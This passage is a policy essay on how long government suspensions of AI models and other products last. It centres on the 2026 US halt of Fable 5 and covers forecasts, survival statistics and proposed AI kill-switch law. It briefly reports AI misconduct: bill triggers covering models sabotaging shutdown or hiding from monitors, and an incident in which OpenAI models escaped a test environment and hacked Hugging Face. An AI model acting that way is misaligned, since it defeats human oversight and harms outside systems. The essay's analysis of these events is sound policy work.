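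On 16 June, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that the government would rescind its ban on foreign use by 30 June at 49%. The market was small, with 93 traders, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

In larger markets, traders bet on whether Americans would get Fable 5 back by 1 July. They put the chance a little under 60% in mid-June, and it briefly reached 73% on Polymarket on 18 June. By the evening of 25 June it had fallen to about 30% on both Polymarket and Kalshi, a rival market. Mythos 5 partially returned the next day, and Fable 5 was back within a week. A 30% forecast is not in itself an error, but the market was further from the outcome five days before the order was lifted than it had been two weeks before. Traders seem to have read each quiet day as a bad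 sign, while the negotiators were meeting daily in private.

FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI agents, tried to work out why the government had issued the order and then predicted what would follow under each explanation. Its figures of 23 June were:

| Explanation for the order | Probability | Median date for US users to get Fable 5 back |
|---|---|---|
| Political leverage over Anthropic | 52% | 9 July |
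| Real fear of foreign access | 30% | 9 July |
| An honest mistake about an ordinary finding | 10% | 3 July |
| A model that is dangerous in anyone's hands | 8% | 18 September |

The forecast's overall median, the date by which a return was as likely as not, was 12 July at first publication on 18 June. It moved to 7 July two days later and to 9 July on 23 June. The model came back on 1 July, so the last median was eight days late, a respectable result given that the dispute had no published conditions.

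A simpler method used by FutureSearch (2026) did better. On 20 June it had also asked directly when Americans would get the model back, without splitting the question by cause, and got a median of 2 July. The writer knew of this forecast but gave more weight to the elaborate one, because the simple one seemed to depend on a deal that had not been reached. The simple forecast's range was wide, with a one in ten chance of a return after 28 August, and one event can't show which method is better in general.

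FutureSearch's forecast was most clearly wrong about foreign users, who regained access on the same day as Americans. It had expected foreigners to regain access many months after Americans, with a median date in the spring of 2027, and gave them only about a 5% chance of regaining it by 1 July.

Because Lutnick's order barred foreigners, FutureSearch inferred that foreigners were probably the worry and that Anthropic would solve the problem by checking nationality, which a change to its privacy policy would allow from about 8 July. But export law can only restrict foreigners, whatever the official using it is worried about. Once Anthropic blocked the jailbreak for everyone, it no longer needed to check nationality. Sacks and the Commerce Department had both said publicly that the jailbreak was the obstacle, and FutureSearch would have done better to believe them on this point.

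FutureSearch later judged that it had done well on three of its four main predictions, including that the dispute would end in a compromise. That is a little generous. It was right that both sides would make concessions, but the compromise it described kept foreign users out and made Americans verify their identities, and the actual deal did neither.

The outcome also doesn't settle why the government acted. The explanations other than real danger had median return dates within six days of one another, so a return on 1 July fits all of them. The return counts mainly against the explanation that the government thought the model too dangerous for anyone, since officials who believed that would hardly have accepted a filter aimed at one technique.

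### GPT-5.6 and a request instead of an order

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had shown officials the models over the previous month. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

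CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company announced a general release late on 7 July and released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", since an executive order of 2 June makes government testing voluntary.

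The official was right about the law, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But OpenAI made its decision while its main rival's best models were offline under threat of criminal penalties. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

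The restriction on GPT-5.6 was not a suspension, because the public had never had the model. OpenAI's customers kept GPT-5.5 while they waited 13 days for a better model, whereas Anthropic's customers went 19 days without a model that some had already built products on. Both companies otherwise went through much the same steps, with tests by CAISI, a short list of approved American users, and then a general release. Neither company had published conditions to meet. The order took only five days longer to resolve than the request, and that gap disappears if the month of previews before GPT-5.6's launch counts as part of the government's review.

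## What predicts how long a suspension lasts

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, tied for fourth shortest among 23 comparable orders. The shortest were a vaccine pause in Germany and a block on social media in Nepal, at four days each, and the longest is India's ban on TikTok, which has lasted more than six years. In each case a government halted something that people were already using, and either called the halt temporary or said how it could be reversed. The comparison leaves out requests, voluntary halts, orders that never took effect, and Japan's reactors, which stopped without a single order. For aircraft, it counts only the American grounding.

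| Order | Days to formal lifting | Days to practical return | Cause known | Written conditions | Bodies that had to agree | Courts | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Germany | 4 | 4 | No | No | 1 | No role | EU regulator's verdict |
| 26 platforms, Nepal | 4 | 4 | Not a fault | Yes | 1 | No role | Deadly protests |
| Grok, Malaysia | 12 | 12 | Yes | General | 1 | No role | New safeguards |
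| Boeing 737-9 | 18 | 20 | In part | Yes | 1 | No role | Inspections |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 | 19 and 14 | Yes | No | 1 | Suit dropped | New filter and a deal |
| Grok, Indonesia | 22 | 22 | Yes | General | 1 | No role | Written promises |
| ChatGPT, Italy | 28 | 28 | Yes | From day 11 | 1 | No role until later | Conditions met |
| DC-10 | 37 | 37 or more | Yes | General | 1 | Ruled too late | Better maintenance |
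| X, Brazil | 39 | 39 | Not a fault | Yes | 1 | Imposed the order | X complied |
| Boeing 787 | 100 | 101 | No | General | 1 | No role | Battery enclosure |
| FTX Japan | 119 | 103, withdrawals only | Yes | General | 1 | Bankruptcy abroad | Order lapsed |
| Deepwater drilling | 135 | 274 | No | General | 1 | Blocked first order | New safety rules |
| MD-11 | At most 183 | 183 | Yes | General | 1 | No role | New part |
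| Twitter, Nigeria | 222 | About 222 | Not a fault | Yes | 1 | Protected users | Twitter's promises |
| TikTok, United States | 368 | Under 1 | Not a fault | Yes | 1 | Upheld the law | Sale |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 616 | 616 or more | Yes | General | 1 | No role | Redesign and training |
| Waymo on freeways | Unfinished at 24 | Not yet | Yes | General | 1 | No role | Unfinished |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Unfinished at 13 months | Not yet | Yes | No | 1 | No role | Unfinished |
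| TikTok, India | Unfinished at six years | Not yet | Not a fault | No | 1 | No role | Unfinished |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Denmark | Never | Never | Yes | No | 1 | No role | Permanent from day 34 |
| Ixchiq | Never | Never | Yes | None known | 1 | No role | Firm gave up |
| Old reactors, Germany | Never | Never | Not a fault | No | Several | Ruled too late | Permanent by law |
| Cruise | Never | Never | Yes | Yes | 2 | No role | Firm gave up on day 413 |

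"Not a fault" covers disputes over a company's conduct or ownership, or over nuclear power itself. "General" means the authority said roughly what it wanted but not exactly what would satisfy it.

### How many orders outlast a month, 100 days or a year

The simplest calculation uses only the 16 orders that authorities have lifted. Of these, 56% lasted more than 30 days, 38% more than 100 days and 13% more than a year, and the median was 38 days. These figures are all too low because most of the excluded orders are long.

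Scholars who study how long government agencies survive have faced the same problem. Lewis's *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* (2002) notes that Carpenter had to correct an earlier agency dataset to account for agencies that still existed when data collection ended.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, includes each unfinished order for as long as it has been observed. For each day when an authority lifts an order, the researcher calculates what fraction of the orders still in force and under observation outlasted that day, then multiplies the running estimate of the share still in force by that fraction. An unfinished order leaves the calculation on its last observed day but does not count as lifted.

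| Day | In force and under observation | Lifted | Fraction outlasting the day | Share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 2 | 21/23 | 91% |
| 12 | 21 | 1 | 20/21 | 87% |
| 18 | 20 | 2 | 18/20 | 78% |
| 22 | 18 | 1 | 17/18 | 74% |
| 28 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 69% |
| 37 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 65% |
| 39 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 60% |
| 100 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 55% |
| 119 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 51% |
| 135 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 46% |
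| 183 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 42% |
| 222 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 37% |

The number of orders under observation drops from 17 to 16 between day 22 and day 28 because California's order on Waymo was 24 days old in early December 2026. An estimated 69% of orders are still in force after 30 days, 55% after 100 and 37% after 365, and the next order was lifted on day 368. The median is 135 days, more than three times the median for lifted orders alone.

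Four orders will never be lifted, because the firm gave up or the government made the halt permanent. The calculation counts them as still in force. Statisticians often remove such cases on the day this happens, which here would leave 54% of orders in force after 100 days and about 32% after a year. But removing them assumes that they would otherwise have had the same chance of being lifted as the rest, which is hard to believe of German reactors that parliament had closed by law.

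### Why a long suspension tends to last longer

This can happen even if no single suspension gets harder to lift. Suppose a government imposes 1,000 suspensions, of which 500 are easy to lift and 500 are hard. Each day it lifts 3% of the remaining easy ones and 0.2% of the remaining hard ones, so on the first day it lifts 1.6% of the total.

After 60 days, about 80 easy suspensions (500 × 0.97⁶⁰) and 443 hard ones (500 × 0.998⁶⁰) remain. Hard suspensions make up 85% of the total, and the average rate at which suspensions end has fallen to about 0.6% a day. Easy suspensions last 33 days on average and hard ones 500, so a new suspension of unknown type can be expected to last about 267 days. If it is still in force on day 60, it can be expected to last another 428.

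The rate at which authorities lifted the real orders fell in a similar way. In their first 30 days, the 23 orders were in force for a combined 580 days, and authorities lifted seven of them, or about 1.2% a day. The rate was 0.3% a day from day 30 to day 100, and under 0.2% a day from day 100 to the end of the first year. Some orders may also have become harder to lift as they aged, as those on old Japanese reactors probably did, but the falling rate cannot show how much this contributed.

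Research on government agencies suggests that the rate may also be low at the beginning. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to be closed. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. They reasoned that politicians close an agency only after learning about it, mostly from rare events such as scandals, so the chance of closure should start low, rise, and then fall. They found that it peaked about five years after an agency began.

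The 23 orders fit this pattern too, though very loosely. Authorities lifted about 0.8% a day in the first 11 days and about 1.5% a day from then to day 30. The early figure is based on two orders, one of which ended because police had shot protesters. The comparison with agencies is also imperfect. Closing an agency is nearly impossible to undo, while a regulator can reimpose a suspension, so regulators should need less evidence to lift a suspension than politicians need to close an agency.

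### Whether anyone can check the repair

If the mix of easy and hard cases explains much of the pattern, the next question is what makes a case easy. Knowing the cause of the problem helps surprisingly little. Officials have lifted nine of the 14 orders where they knew the cause, at least in part, and all three where they did not know it.

The 787 is the clearest exception, since it returned after 100 days although nobody could say why its battery had failed. By contrast, engineers understood the 737 MAX's basic flaw and had new software by day 64, but the grounding lasted another 552 days. The FDA knew that live virus in the Ixchiq vaccine was making people ill, but the company could not repair the vaccine because the live virus itself was the problem.

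A better predictor is whether someone can run a test with a clear end point. Mechanics could look for the 737-9's bolts, Brazil's Supreme Court could check X's payments, and Boeing could make battery cells fail inside a steel box. The search for other faults in the MAX had no such end point.

A regulator's distrust of a firm does not always prolong a suspension. It seems to have done so for Cruise and the 737 MAX. But in January 2024 the FAA distrusted Boeing enough to cap its production, and still let the 737-9 fly again after 18 days. The Trump administration lifted the June order while it was fighting Anthropic in court. Distrust probably matters most when the regulator has to rely on the firm's own account of what happened, as California did with Cruise.

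### What written conditions do

Authorities have lifted 14 of the 16 orders with written conditions, counting even general conditions. They have lifted two of the seven orders without written conditions, the order on Fable 5 and Germany's vaccine pause. No other predictor separates the lifted orders from the rest as clearly.

Written conditions may not cause a suspension to end, however. An authority has a reason to state conditions only if it intends to let the product return, and the Indian government did not intend this with TikTok. Nepal's government put its conditions in writing but dropped the ban without getting what it had asked for.

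Suspensions with detailed conditions seem to be shorter. The seven orders that had them lasted a median of 39 days, compared with 100 to 119 days for the nine with general conditions, depending on when Waymo returns. But there are large exceptions. Cruise had a list of eight questions and never came back, and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, took a year to meet an easily understood condition.

*Regulatory Exit*, by the law professors Ruhl and Salzman, classifies government withdrawals from regulation by whether officials set the terms before or after they step in, and whether the terms are clear. The 737-9 order is close to what they call a mapped exit, with clear terms from the start. Cruise faced an uncertain exit, because the terms were known but an official had to judge whether the company had met them. Italy listed its terms for ChatGPT on day 11, which makes that case an adaptive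 exit. The government set no clear terms for Fable 5 before or after stepping in, which is a messy exit. Ruhl and Salzman expect messy exits to need blunt political intervention.

Their example of an uncertain exit is the removal of a species from the US endangered list, which requires officials to show that the original threats no longer exist. They call this proving a negative, and the FAA had a similar task with the MAX. They also describe a de facto exit, in which a rule stays on the books but nobody enforces it. The American law applied to TikTok for 368 days and went unenforced for almost all of them.

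Ruhl and Salzman warn against ending a suspension too early as well as too late. A second halt can follow a short one, as happened in flu research. In January 2013, virologists ended their own pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, after consulting mostly one another. Safety lapses at US federal laboratories followed, and in October 2014 the government stopped funding such work on three kinds of virus. Herzog and Parson (2016) describe this case in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, a study of 12 historical moratoria.

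### Who has to agree, and what courts add

In 21 of the 23 cases a single body could lift the order. These orders lasted anywhere from four days to more than six years, so having one decision-maker does not guarantee a quick reversal. Most of the evidence that extra bodies slow reversal comes from Japan's reactors, which are outside the 23 cases. When many bodies must agree, a product may return slowly, but the contrast with Germany suggests that it is also harder to abolish.

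Courts did not permanently end any of these 23 orders. A judge blocked the first drilling moratorium for 20 days, but no rig went back to work as a result. Rulings on the DC-10 and the German reactors came too late to affect those halts. Courts did end two long bans outside the group, India's banking ban on cryptocurrency exchanges after 698 days and Turkey's block on Wikipedia after 991. Courts acted fastest in South Korea, where judges stopped suspensions before they began. A company that cannot get an early stay will usually wait longer for a judgment than for the regulator to lift the suspension.

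A lawsuit could still shorten a suspension by making officials worry that they will lose. The suit over Fable 5 began a week before the government lifted the order, but talks were already well advanced, so the case is weak evidence of this effect.

### Users, substitutes and money

Mass use did not protect TikTok from a lasting ban in India, but its users had other apps to turn to. Six of the seven orders that authorities have not lifted concern products with ready substitutes: the AstraZeneca vaccine in Denmark, Ixchiq, German nuclear power, Cruise, TikTok in India and DeepSeek. The seventh, on Waymo's freeway rides, is too recent to judge.

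Many products with substitutes came back quickly, including X, Grok and Fable 5. A substitute seems to make a permanent halt possible but not likely. The owner's wishes matter as much, as the different outcomes for FedEx's and UPS's MD-11s show.

Some evidence suggests that the FAA takes the industry's finances into account. The NTSB recommends safety measures without regard to cost, and the FAA, which does weigh costs, decides whether to adopt them. *Is Regulatory Rulemaking State-Contingent?* (Barrage, 2014), a preliminary draft, uses this division to separate the supply of safety proposals from the FAA's willingness to act. When the airline industry's growth rate was eight percentage points higher, the FAA adopted two to three percentage points more of the recommendations issued the following year. For comparison, the NTSB has rated about 80% of the FAA's responses since 1974 acceptable.

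Those recommendations propose new rules rather than groundings, and a slump could either shorten or lengthen a grounding. Airlines can less easily afford repairs and lost flights in a slump, so the FAA might be more eager to let an aircraft return. But airlines also need fewer aircraft, which reduces the pressure to lift a grounding. The pandemic's effect on the MAX grounding suggests that the second effect can be stronger.

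### Time limits that governments renew

Four of the 23 orders had an end date from the start. Japanese regulators renewed the order on FTX Japan once and then let it lapse. The Interior Department lifted the drilling moratorium 49 days early. Denmark extended its vaccine pause and then made it permanent, and Germany did much the same with its reactors. Each government had to make a decision because of the end date, but two of the four made the suspension permanent.

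The wider record of temporary powers is just as mixed. Researchers have rarely studied sunset clauses seriously, according to the foreword to Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy. One exception is Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, which summarises research on Israel's parliament. The share of new Israeli laws that were temporary rose from 3.5% in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth, and most of the temporary laws in the study expired, contrary to what scholars had assumed.

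Emergency powers seem harder to end. Israel's parliament, which let most of those laws lapse, has renewed the country's state of emergency so often that renewal has become routine, according to *Permanent Emergency*, an article in a Temple University law journal. The article also describes a French state of emergency that the government declared for 12 days and that lasted, through renewals, until 2017.

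In 1973 a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in force in the United States, including a banking emergency from 1933, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website. To keep emergencies from continuing by default, Congress passed a law in 1976 that ends each one after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

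Presidents have found the notices easy to publish. Of the 33 emergencies they declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, nine were still in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. The Center lists only one of the 33 as having expired because it wasn't renewed, and a new emergency with much the same effect had already replaced it. Another lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice was late, and the president then continued it.

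*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study of US states by Jones and Quandt, helps to explain the difference. It covers 1963 to 2022 and separates time limits on agencies from time limits on rules, according to *New Research* from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that employs one of them. Jones and Quandt conclude that time limits improve government when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit". They measured the efficiency of state governments, not the length of suspensions, but their distinction between active and automatic renewal fits the order on FTX Japan, which would lapse unless officials chose to renew it.

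### Safety, principle and leverage

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. Some buy time to study and control a risk, some mark a partial victory for people who think an activity wrong in itself, and some keep the parties to a negotiation from provoking one another while they talk. Evidence that the activity is safe can end the first kind but rarely the second. For example, scientists advising the International Whaling Commission have repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without endangering them, and opponents of whaling have criticised the methods or raised new uncertainties.

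In 1999, 12 EU member states announced that they would block further approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules. European regulators kept finding the crops safe, but the dispute continued because opponents also distrusted the assessors and the companies. The EU passed new rules in 2001 and 2003 and approved its next crop in April 2004, though officially there had never been a moratorium. Favorable safety findings also failed to settle the matter in Germany in 2011, when a safety commission found the country's nuclear reactors fairly robust but parliament voted to close them.

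Herzog and Parson's bargaining moratoria are agreements between states that restrain one another, such as the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica. A government that blocks an app to get concessions restrains only the company. Such blocks ended after 39 days in Brazil and 222 in Nigeria, when the companies agreed to terms, and the American law on TikTok led to a sale after 368 days. As a group, these cases were no shorter or longer than the safety cases. A government using a block as leverage can lift it as soon as it gets what it wants, but the company may take a long time to give in.

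### How far the 23 orders can be trusted

The 23 cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and a halt can become famous by being dramatic, expensive or very long. The FDA's record of clinical holds is much closer to complete, and 49% of the holds on new applications in fiscal year 2013 were still in place after a year, compared with the 37% estimated here. Small choices also change the estimate, and counting the European and Chinese groundings of the 737 MAX separately would raise it to 42%. Even if the 23 cases were a fair sample, the margin of error would run from roughly 17% to 57%.

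With so few cases, chance can produce convincing patterns. If written conditions made no difference, a split as uneven as 14 of 16 against two of seven would occur through luck alone only about 1% of the time. But testing eight predictors raises the chance of at least one such false alarm to about 8%.

The predictors also often occur together. The 737-9 had a fault that mechanics could see, written conditions for its return, one regulator, an owner eager to fly and no deaths, so it is impossible to say which of these brought it back in 18 days. Companies can restore a halted online service within hours, an advantage that is easy to mistake for good policy, while FedEx needed months to get its MD-11s flying.

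Motive is the least reliable variable to include when comparing suspensions. Someone who already knows how long each suspension lasted will tend to label the short ones safety measures and the long ones political, then conclude that political motives make suspensions last longer. Guessing the motive before the outcome is known avoids this bias, but the outcome may not show whether the guess was right, as happened with FutureSearch's forecast for Fable 5.

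## Emergency powers over AI and how a suspension should end

The US government halted Fable 5 under export law, and Italy halted ChatGPT under data protection law, though neither law was written with AI models in mind. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill meant for halting AI models. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they wrote that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

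Most existing and proposed powers over AI specify in detail how officials can halt a model, but not how it can return to use. Two older laws are more specific about how a suspension ends.

| Power or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Can officials halt something already in use? | Time limit | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | No | 30 days of voluntary review | Does not apply |
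| US export control letter | In force | Yes | None | A Commerce Department decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Yes | None | No clause |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | In force | Yes | None | A Commission decision, which can rest on the firm's commitments |
| EU data protection law, urgent orders | In force | Yes, in one country | Three months | The order lapses or a European body takes over |
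| US suspension of trading in a security | In force | Yes, for securities | Ten business days | The order lapses |

### A review with a deadline but no power to stop

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ten days before the Commerce Department halted Fable 5. It directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

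The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PBS suggested that a longer review might have looked too burdensome in a fast-moving industry. The public may still wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends at the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, and the order does not limit how long those partners have the model before the public gets it. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days at a similar stage.

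The order also has no provision for a model that does badly in the tests. The developer could release it anyway, and officials who wanted to prevent that would have to ask the developer not to or use another law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates". It also pointed out that classified thresholds would let officials widen or narrow the review without telling anyone.

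The administration then kept the detailed rules of the review private. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026), and the Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

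### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The difference between a voluntary promise and an order mattered within weeks. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their research on breaking encryption. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

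VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

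On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that did not mention a request or announce a pause. According to the text published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

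Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If there was a pause, outsiders can't tell when it started, what it covered or whether it is over. An order at least leaves a document that journalists can obtain, as Bloomberg did with Lutnick's letter in June.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy here. A public order in November to stop work on a particular kind of cipher would have shown every other laboratory where to look. A pause in research also takes nothing away from users, so they have less need to know when it will end.

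Even so, officials could have included an end condition in the request without revealing anything, because the remedy is already public. Once important systems have moved to the post-quantum standards, most of the reason for a pause disappears. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer, so somebody would still have to decide how many of the world's systems must move before the research can resume.

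VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models before their release, and he compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He thought the cooperation on encryption looked like smart governance. It may be, but blocking models before release raises a different problem. Fable 5's halt became public at once because its users lost access, whereas an unreleased model has no users to notice that it was blocked.

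Governments can also use voluntary promises as the basis for further requests. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the administration's AI task force, responded to the companies' statement by reminding them of their commitments in the accord.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill would give officials a formal power. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the largest AI developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a system once a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

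- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

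The sponsors presented the bill as a response to two incidents, but it might not have applied to either. One was the June order. None of the four triggers clearly covers a jailbreak, in which people misuse a model that is otherwise under control. The revenue test might also have excluded Fable 5, which was three days old when the Commerce Department acted. If the test refers to a particular model, no model could qualify in the year of its release. The department's power to revise the definitions each year might solve this.

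OpenAI disclosed the other incident two days before the bill. Its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, and that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models got out.

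The bill has no clause on how an order ends, and it sets no expiry date, conditions for return or duty to review the order. Officials must check that the company has obeyed, but the bill does not require anyone to check whether the danger has passed. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. That court took about six months to rule on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, ten times as long as the June halt lasted.

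Some of its provisions would still help a suspended model return to use. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, which investigators would need to find the cause of the incident. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary would have to report the reasons for it to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who had just won a place in the Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

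### Powers in Europe and a British proposal

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that runs chatbots, to reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. This resembles what Anthropic and Lutnick improvised in June, except that European law provides for it in advance. But the Act sets no deadline for reversing a restriction.

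National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that pose a risk. They can give the operator up to 15 working days to correct the problem or withdraw the system, and can restrict it themselves if the operator does neither. If neither another country nor the Commission objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified. Passing this deadline therefore strengthens a European restriction, whereas a restriction under a law with a time limit would end at its deadline. Companies have a right to be heard, and after an urgent measure the authority must hear them as soon as possible and review its decision.

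A proposed amendment in Britain would instead allow the shutdown of data centres. The advantage is that a shutdown would stop any model running there, including open-weight ones. But hospitals and banks may use the same machines, so it is hard to halt one model without halting much else. A model's owner could also move it to a data centre abroad.

Anthropic proposed in June that the government be able to block a model's deployment. Such a block would differ from a suspension, but it raises the same question of who has to act. If a release needs government approval, the model stays off the market until the government acts, whereas if the government must object by a certain date, the model can be released once that date passes without an objection.

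### Two laws with a clock

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can halt trading in a company's shares without notice or a hearing for up to ten business days. In the 1970s it got around the limit by issuing a new order each time the old one ran out. It kept shares in Canadian Javelin, a mining company, off the market this way for more than a year. Samuel Sloan, an investor who traded the shares, challenged the practice in court.

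The SEC argued that it could renew a ten-day trading halt whenever it again found one necessary. The Supreme Court rejected this in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) because the ten-day limit would then have meant very little. It called the power to stop trading without a hearing "an awesome power" and noted that Congress had given the SEC slower procedures for longer halts. The ruling bars repeated orders based on a single set of circumstances, but a new danger can still justify a new halt.

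The orders against Canadian Javelin had expired by the time the Court decided the case, which would normally make it moot. Mootness defeated the lawsuits over deepwater drilling and Fable 5, but the justices heard this case anyway because such short orders would otherwise always end before a court could examine them. Anyone who sues over the next short halt of an AI model could make the same argument.

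Trading does not always resume when a trading halt ends. If a share is sold through dealers and not on an exchange, brokers generally have to review current information about the company before they can publish prices again. A small company can therefore be left waiting after its halt ends, as the drillers were in 2011.

EU data protection law allows a longer emergency period, in which a national authority can act alone for up to three months against a company that normally answers to another country's regulator. If the authority wants a lasting measure, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an urgent decision.

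Two cases ended in opposite ways. In 2021 Hamburg's regulator barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The European Data Protection Board declined to impose a lasting measure, and the order lapsed. In 2023 Norway's regulator temporarily barred Meta from using people's online behaviour to target advertisements. Shortly before the three months ran out, the Board sided with Norway and had the ban extended to the whole European Economic Area. Because of the deadline, each regulator had to persuade the Board in order to keep its restrictions in place, whereas American presidents could renew emergencies by publishing a notice.

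Italy's ban on ChatGPT had no such limit, because OpenAI had no European office in 2023 and Italy did not need the emergency procedure.

### What is different about an AI model

Lifting a suspension early is less risky for a hosted AI model than for an aircraft, because the company can switch the model off again within hours. But if hackers use the model in the meantime, switching it off will not recover anything they stole.

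None of this holds for an open-weight model. Once people have copied it, an order can only stop its developer from hosting it, so the only useful time to stop the model is before its release. The Kill Switch bill covers companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights seems to fall outside it. Lieu stressed the danger from closed models in CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

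Competing models also complicate a suspension. If several models can write the same exploit, halting one mostly moves its users, including the dangerous ones, to the others. By contrast, the FAA could ground the 737-9 without worrying that passengers would board another aircraft with the same loose door plug.

Nobody can show that a model will resist every jailbreak, so the condition for lifting a suspension has to be a tolerable failure rate, measured against a stated set of attacks.

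An AI model can also become obsolete during a long review. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX after 616 days, and airlines still wanted it. A frontier model is likely to have a successor in much less time than that, and its developer would then have little reason to finish fixing the original. If the suspension order names only the original model, a successor with the same weakness may go on sale.

### When the danger is real

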